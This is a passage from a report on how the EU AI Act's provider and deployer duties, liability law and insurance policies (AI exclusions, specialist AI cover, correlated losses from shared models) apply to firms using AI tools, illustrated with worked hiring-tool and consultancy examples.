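The fourth gap may matter most for a tool that runs on a rented model. If the software firm measures the tool's accuracy in March and the model's provider releases a new version in June, the firm should test the tool again, because it must keep the tool's performance consistent. A retailer can require this retest in its contract and ask for the results.

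The retailer also has no right under the Act to the documents that the model provider prepares for firms building on the model, because the retailer has only bought a finished tool.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on a provider's much heavier duties, sometimes without realising it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, this happens if it does any of the following:

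- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The retailer would meet the first condition if it renamed the hiring tool after itself, though a contract could still allocate the duties differently. It might meet the second by retraining the tool on its own past hiring decisions. The second condition, as defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, covers changes that the provider did not plan for when it assessed the system and that either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

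The third condition is the easiest to meet by accident. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a human resources department that uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates. They conclude that the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the result by hand. The company would then have to manage the system's risks, document how the system works, assess whether it complies with the Act and state how accurate it is. A company that uses a chatbot through the vendor's website can do little of this.

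According to draft Commission guidance from May 2026, which Mayer Brown summarises, using AI to look for discriminatory wording in a job advertisement is not high-risk. Having AI write a job description from qualifications that a person has chosen is probably not high-risk either. If the AI chooses the qualifications, the use is high-risk.

#### When the original provider must help

The original provider must normally cooperate with a company that becomes a provider in one of these ways. The Omnibus made this duty more specific by requiring the original provider, where relevant to compliance, to supply sufficient technical documentation, give targeted access for testing, and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". This is the Act's clearest requirement that a company share what it knows about its product's failures.

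The original provider has no duty to help a customer that turns its system into a high-risk one if it has clearly specified that customers must not do so. Providers of general-purpose chatbots have another strong reason to set this restriction, because under the draft guidance a system itself counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses.

It would be unfair to make the chatbot company support a use it had forbidden. But the exception leaves the human resources department with a provider's duties and without the information it needs to carry them out. The sensible response is to buy a tool made for hiring, or to do the screening without AI.

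#### Written agreements with suppliers

The software firm can also get information from its suppliers. A company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and help it will give to enable the provider to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how this will work when a firm downloads a model and never speaks to its developer.

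Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that the Act hardly specifies what these agreements must contain. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and several members supported the project or commented on it. The lack of detail lets companies adapt the agreement to the product, but a supplier that fears open-ended demands may refuse to sell for high-risk uses. The Commission can publish voluntary model terms, which would help small firms with little bargaining power.

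In a longer chain, where the hiring tool runs on one company's chatbot and the chatbot uses another company's model, the chatbot company may not have full information about the model. If an AI agent consults a search engine while working, the search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system, and Schnurr doubts that the agent's provider could easily get a written agreement from it. The open-source exemption would rarely apply, because a free website is not usually open-source.

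### When changing a model makes a firm its provider

The software firm may also want to fine-tune the general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this makes the firm the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing operations that went into training the original model.

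For many language models, the number of training operations is roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Suppose the original model has 8 billion parameters and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³.

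The software firm fine-tunes the model once on 200,000 old job applications of 1,000 tokens each. This takes about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The firm would need 25,000 times as much data to reach the threshold.

If a firm does not know how much computing the original training took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The software firm's computing would still be about 1/3,500 of the lower figure. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and says it may revise its approach.

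A firm that crosses that threshold normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. Its duties are heavier if the original model posed systemic risk, because the modified model is then also treated as posing systemic risk.

The software firm has the same duties for the hiring tool even if it stays below the threshold, because it is still the provider of a high-risk system, though not of the model inside it.

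#### Criticisms of the compute test

Hacker and Holweg criticise the Commission's consultation draft of the test, which used the same one-third share. They accept that it is clear and easy to apply, but object mainly that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. Training on the software firm's 200,000 applications could teach the model to repeat years of biased hiring, even though it took very little computing.

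The test also does not cover changes that involve no training, such as rewriting the model's standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents. Either change can create new dangers.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add consequence scanning, a structured review of what could go wrong. If the review revealed a major risk, a firm would become the model's provider however little computing it had used. For instance, fine-tuning a model on news reports could lead it to generate text accusing a real person of a crime, a risk the firm should foresee from the type of data it is adding.

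Their proposal leaves some dangerous changes outside the rules on general-purpose models. In another example, a company connects a model to an outdated maintenance manual, and the model's answers endanger workers. Tests that compare the answers with the manual would not find the error, because the manual is wrong. Hacker and Holweg therefore leave this case to negligence law, which gives the company a reason to choose the right manual.

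The proposal would catch risks that the compute test misses, but firms would find the result harder to predict, because two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a risk was "major" when they should agree about a factor of 25,000. The extra review would also add less than it seems to for the hiring tool, since the high-risk rules will already require the software firm to look for bias.

Hacker and Holweg also suggest that the provider test the original model in general use and the firm modifying it test the new version in its intended setting. If the provider keeps the original, comparing the two versions should show whether fine-tuning introduced a fault, much as saved versions of a program can show who introduced a security flaw. The comparison may not settle who is responsible if fine-tuning worsened a weakness already in the original model.

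### Why the consultancy gets little help

The consultancy's report, advertisement and web form are not high-risk uses, so the model's provider does not have to declare an accuracy level for any of them, and the consultancy does not have to appoint anyone to oversee the model. The consultancy also has no right to the documents that providers supply to firms that build on their models, because it only uses the model to produce text and code.

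The Act requires the provider to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Neither would have revealed that the advertisement contained copied text. The summary may name the main data sources, but the consultancy cannot search it for a particular sentence.

Some transparency duties could apply. If the advertisement had included a realistic AI-generated picture of an event that never happened, the consultancy might have had to label it as a deepfake. Readers would then know where the picture came from, but the label would not help the consultancy find an error.

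From December 2027, however, the consultancy could become the provider of a high-risk system if it used the same chatbot to rank applicants for an analyst's job.

### How a breach can support a claim

A breach of the Act does not automatically entitle a victim to damages, but it can make another claim easier to prove. In a product liability case, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. This could help a patient injured by a medical AI system, but not an applicant who lost only the chance of a job.

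In a negligence claim, a breach of the AI Act is evidence that a company did not take reasonable care. German law also lets people claim damages for the breach of a law that is meant to protect them. Courts have yet to decide which parts of the AI Act qualify as such a law.

The claimant must still show that the breach caused the loss. Suppose the software firm knew about the 23% error rate and left it out of the instructions. If the retailer can show that it would have reviewed the 20 applications by hand had it known the rate, the omission probably caused some of the wrongful rejections. If the retailer deleted its logs after three months, the deletion broke the rules but did not cause anyone's rejection, though the missing logs could still hurt the retailer's defence.

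Disclosure also affects the deployer's position, because a retailer that received the 23% figure and ignored it would struggle to argue that it could not have detected the problem. Similarly, Hacker and Holweg think a model's provider should generally not be liable for a risk that arises solely from how a customer uses the model, unless the provider failed to warn of known limitations.

The Act does not override the liability caps described earlier, so a retailer that compensates applicants may recover little from the software firm. Proof that the firm deliberately hid the error rate could help the retailer recover more than the cap allows.

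### Why compliance may not defeat a claim

The deployer's duties under Article 26 apply "without prejudice to" its other obligations in EU or national law. Following the instructions is therefore good evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. If several rejected applicants with career breaks complained, a court might expect the retailer to investigate, even if the instructions mentioned no such problem.

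The compute threshold in the Commission's guidelines applies only to the AI Act, so a firm 25,000 times below it could still count as the manufacturer of a modified product under product liability law. Hacker and Holweg want to align the two regimes, so that a company would become a new provider and a new manufacturer at the same point. This would be simpler for companies, but if courts adopted the Commission's compute test for both, a victim could lose a claim against the firm whose small change made the product dangerous.

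Discrimination law may leave the retailer most exposed. Women take more career breaks than men, so a tool that marks applicants down for them could indirectly discriminate against women. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU Court of Justice held that where national law makes employers pay damages for sex discrimination, their liability cannot depend on fault. The retailer could try to justify its selection method, but a ranking that is wrong about almost a quarter of these applicants would be hard to defend. The retailer could therefore owe them compensation even if it had followed every instruction and had no practical way to detect the error.

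## What insurers cover and exclude

A business that has to pay for an AI error it could not have detected may be able to recover the loss from an insurer if its policy covers that kind of loss. But since 2025, many American insurers have sought permission to exclude losses involving AI.

### Which policy fits which loss

| The consultancy's loss | Policy most likely to cover it | Common obstacle |
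|---|---|---|
| $40,000 refund for the false citation | Professional indemnity, which Americans call errors and omissions (E&O) | Many policies exclude refunds of the firm's own fees |
| $30,000 copyright award | General liability or media liability | General liability usually covers copying only in the firm's own advertising |
| $200,000 data breach | Cyber | The insurer may refuse to pay if the firm misdescribed its security when it applied |

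Professional indemnity insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover, pays for claims that careless work caused a client's loss. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, suggests in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that businesses with E&O cover may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot outputs. The consultancy refunded its client's fee, a loss these policies often exclude. It would have a better claim if the client had also lost money by acting on the report.

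American general liability policies have two main parts: Coverage A, for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, for "personal and advertising injury", which includes copying someone's work in an advertisement. Coverage B would probably not have applied if the copied passage had appeared in the client report.

Some losses could fall under several policies or none. The law firm Fenwick warns of "gap risk" as insurers narrow their AI cover separately for each type of policy. For example, a cyber insurer might classify the loss from the faulty web form as a professional error, while the professional indemnity insurer classifies it as a data breach.

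### Silent AI

Most older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". If such a policy covers careless advice, it should cover the false citation whether an analyst or a model invented the study. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They added exclusions and then sold separate cyber policies.

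Silent cover can be uncertain when AI acts by itself. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes advice to security chiefs to check how their policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does.

### The new exclusions

#### The standard forms

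The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers base their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury;
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury;
- CG 35 08 removes injury and damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

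All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content, including code. Courts read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only some causal connection, according to *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026). A builder who used AI for one estimate could therefore lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to.

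Either of the first two forms would remove the consultancy's cover for the copied advertisement but leave its professional indemnity and cyber policies unchanged, because ISO wrote the forms for general liability. The forms therefore remove cover for the one loss that the provider may already have agreed to indemnify. They also apply regardless of how hard the error was to detect, so a firm that published an obscure memorised passage loses its cover just as a firm that ignored an obvious copy does.

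#### Broader exclusions

Some insurers have written broader exclusions that apply to professional work. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for E&O and directors' policies among others, applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", as quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" lets the insurer invoke the exclusion if a claimant only asserts that AI was involved.

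Berkley's wording also excludes a policyholder's failure to identify content that someone else made with AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). If a freelancer gave the consultancy an AI-written chapter citing an invented study, the consultancy could lose its cover for not noticing that AI wrote the chapter.

#### How many policies contain them

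The best figures on generative AI exclusions count regulatory filings, not policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one exclusion in 40 states for three types of policy could account for 120 records. The filings can't show how many policies contain an exclusion, so they don't support the headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

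More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests, according to reporting cited by CSIS. But Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) explains that insurers often file a form to keep it available and then use it only for selected customers. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

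About 40% of the generative AI exclusions filed early in the year were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a loss exceeds an ordinary policy's limit. A business might therefore be insured for the first $1 million of its AI losses but not for anything above that.

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher describes CG 40 47 as "beginning to appear" on policies. The exclusions are widely available and already on some customers' policies, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many.

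Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude AI. A broker says in Insurance Business' *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that some insurers in Britain explicitly cover AI up to the policy's full limit, while one or two cap that cover at around £250,000. Even the lower figure would exceed the consultancy's $200,000 loss. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are also adding explicit AI cover to other major business policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

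### Policies written for AI errors

A few specialists sell the cover that other insurers are removing.

| Policy | Who can buy it | What triggers payment | How the insurer assesses the AI | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Businesses that build AI into products or operations | Claims over hallucinations, inaccuracies or measurable underperformance | Independent certification of the system | $25 million |
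| Munich Re's aiSure | Businesses with a defined AI application | Performance falls below an agreed level | Tests against an agreed accuracy or error rate | None found |
| AIUC | Companies with AI agents | Liability for what the agents do | Audits against its own standard, AIUC-1 | $50 million |
| Testudo | Businesses that use vendors' generative AI, but not the vendors | Claims made while the policy is in force | Basic facts about the business, its use of AI and the underlying model | None found |

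The details come from Armilla AI (2026), Fortune (2025), CSIS and Big I. None of them gives a price, but Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company can quote one within an hour. Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product in the United States filled the gap left by the exclusions. Admitted insurers hold a state licence, and a state fund generally protects their customers if the insurer fails.

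A business also has to check that the policy covers its kind of AI use. AXA XL, a large insurer, added generative AI cover to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so the addition would not cover a consultancy that rents a chatbot.

Performance cover and liability cover protect against different losses. Suppose the retailer insures its hiring tool against an error rate above 5%. The tool's error rate is much higher for applicants with career breaks, but its overall rate is exactly 5%, so the insurer owes nothing. If one of those applicants wins $100,000 from the retailer, the retailer needs a liability policy that covers the individual error.

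Testudo's policy, as Big I described it before its launch, fits two of the consultancy's losses fairly well. It covers other people's financial losses from negligent errors in AI outputs, as well as copyright claims. It also covers disclosure of protected information "through inclusion in AI outputs", but that may not include a breach in which an attacker reads a database through a flaw in AI-written code.

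#### Paid claims

There is little public evidence of insurers paying AI claims. Testudo's chief executive says that traditional insurers are paying them under silent cover, but gives no examples and has a competing product to sell. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). There seems to be no public account of a paid claim under an AI-specific policy, so buyers cannot yet judge how readily insurers pay under such policies.

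### One fault, 1,000 claims

Insurers can predict their total losses fairly well when customers' losses are independent of one another. But a model shared by many customers can make the same error for all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $200,000 loss. In one case, the firms' failures are independent. In the other, the firms share a model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it causes the loss at all of them.

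| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | $2 million | $2 million |
| Usual pattern | Around ten losses a year | No losses in 99 years out of 100, then 1,000 |
| Money the insurer needs available | $4 million, enough in over 99.8% of years | $200 million |
| Premium per firm | $2,100 | $11,900 |

The average loss is $2,000 per firm in both cases. The rest of the premium pays for the insurer's reserves. With a shared fault, premiums for average losses bring in $2 million, and investors have to provide the other $198 million. If investors want an extra 5% a year for taking the risk, that costs $9.9 million, or $9,900 per firm. The insurance then costs $11,900 per firm before the insurer's own expenses, almost as much as the consultancy's $12,000 subscription.

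More customers do not solve the problem. For *n* firms, each with chance *p* of losing *L*, the standard deviation of the total loss, a measure of how widely it varies from year to year, is

$$L\sqrt{np(1-p)} \quad \text{or} \quad nL\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

for independent failures and a shared fault respectively. The second is larger by a factor of √*n*, which is about 32 for 1,000 firms and 100 for 10,000.

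Spreading the customers across models helps. With 200 firms on each of five models, one fault would cost $40 million, and the same calculation gives a premium of $3,900. But this assumes the models fail independently, and providers that train on similar data may produce models with similar faults. The shared-fault case is also extreme, since firms use a model for different tasks and some would catch the error.

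CSIS proposes that the US government cover the most extreme shared losses, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. It acknowledges that AI is harder to cover this way, because a nuclear accident happens at one known site while a model's fault can cause losses in thousands of businesses.

### When the error happened and when somebody noticed

An error can stay hidden until after the policy that would have covered it has ended. Suppose the consultancy delivers its report in June 2026, when its professional indemnity policy neither names nor excludes AI. The insurer adds an AI exclusion on 1 January 2027, and the client discovers the false citation in March.

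Professional indemnity is usually "claims-made" insurance, so the policy in force when the claim arrives has to cover it. The 2027 exclusion would defeat the claim, even though the firm had cover when it made the mistake. If the firm had found the error in November 2026, it could usually have notified its insurer of a likely claim and kept the older policy's cover, but a firm cannot give notice of an error it does not know about.

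Whether a general liability policy applies often depends on when the harm occurs. For example, DAN RRG's *Commercial General Liability* (2026), a policy for diving businesses, covers only occurrences "which take place during the policy period". Under such a policy, an exclusion added in 2027 would not affect a claim made in 2028 for an injury in December 2026. But if faulty AI-written instructions from 2026 first injured someone in 2027, the 2027 policy and its exclusion would normally apply.

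An AI policy bought in 2027 may not cover the consultancy's earlier work, because claims-made policies often exclude work done before a set date. The consultancy should ask for a date earlier than its first use of AI. It may already have delivered work with errors it has not found, so it should also ask at each renewal whether the insurer has added an exclusion.

### Does insurance encourage fewer errors?

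Insurance can weaken a deployer's reason to check, a problem economists call moral hazard. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the software firm would earn $10,000 from a release that would cause $30,000 of harm on average. If an insurer paid 80% of the harm and charged the same premium however the firm behaved, the firm's average share would be $6,000. Because that is less than it would earn, the firm would release the program without checking, even if it knew that the AI's answer was a hallucination.

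The insurer could correct this by charging careful firms less, but it would have to know which firms were careful. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, cited by CSIS, found that insurers collected little information about how customers used AI. Armilla's certification and AIUC's audits should help to provide this information. Testudo quotes a price within an hour, which is more practical for a small firm, but that price can hardly reflect how well the firm's staff check citations.

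CSIS hopes that AI insurers will raise standards, as car insurers did by funding crash tests. But the researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. AI insurers may do the same unless they can verify what customers tell them.

An insurance exclusion affects a deployer much as liability does, so it encourages checks only where they can detect failures. If the deployer cannot pay, the exclusion also leaves the victim without compensation.

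The provider has less reason to respond, because its liability cap also limits claims by its customers' insurers. If a shared fault cost $200 million, those insurers could recover at most $12 million from the provider.

Premiums could influence providers more than these claims do. If a model cut the annual chance of a $200,000 loss from 1% to 0.5%, it would save an average of $1,000 per customer per year. An insurer that passed on the saving would give customers a reason to choose that model, and its provider a reason to invest in accuracy that customers could not otherwise see. This requires insurers to compare models. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that they could not do so for the most advanced models, partly because providers restricted access and partly because public benchmarks no longer distinguished between those models. A provider that makes its model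 safer may therefore not see its customers' premiums fall until insurers can make the comparison.
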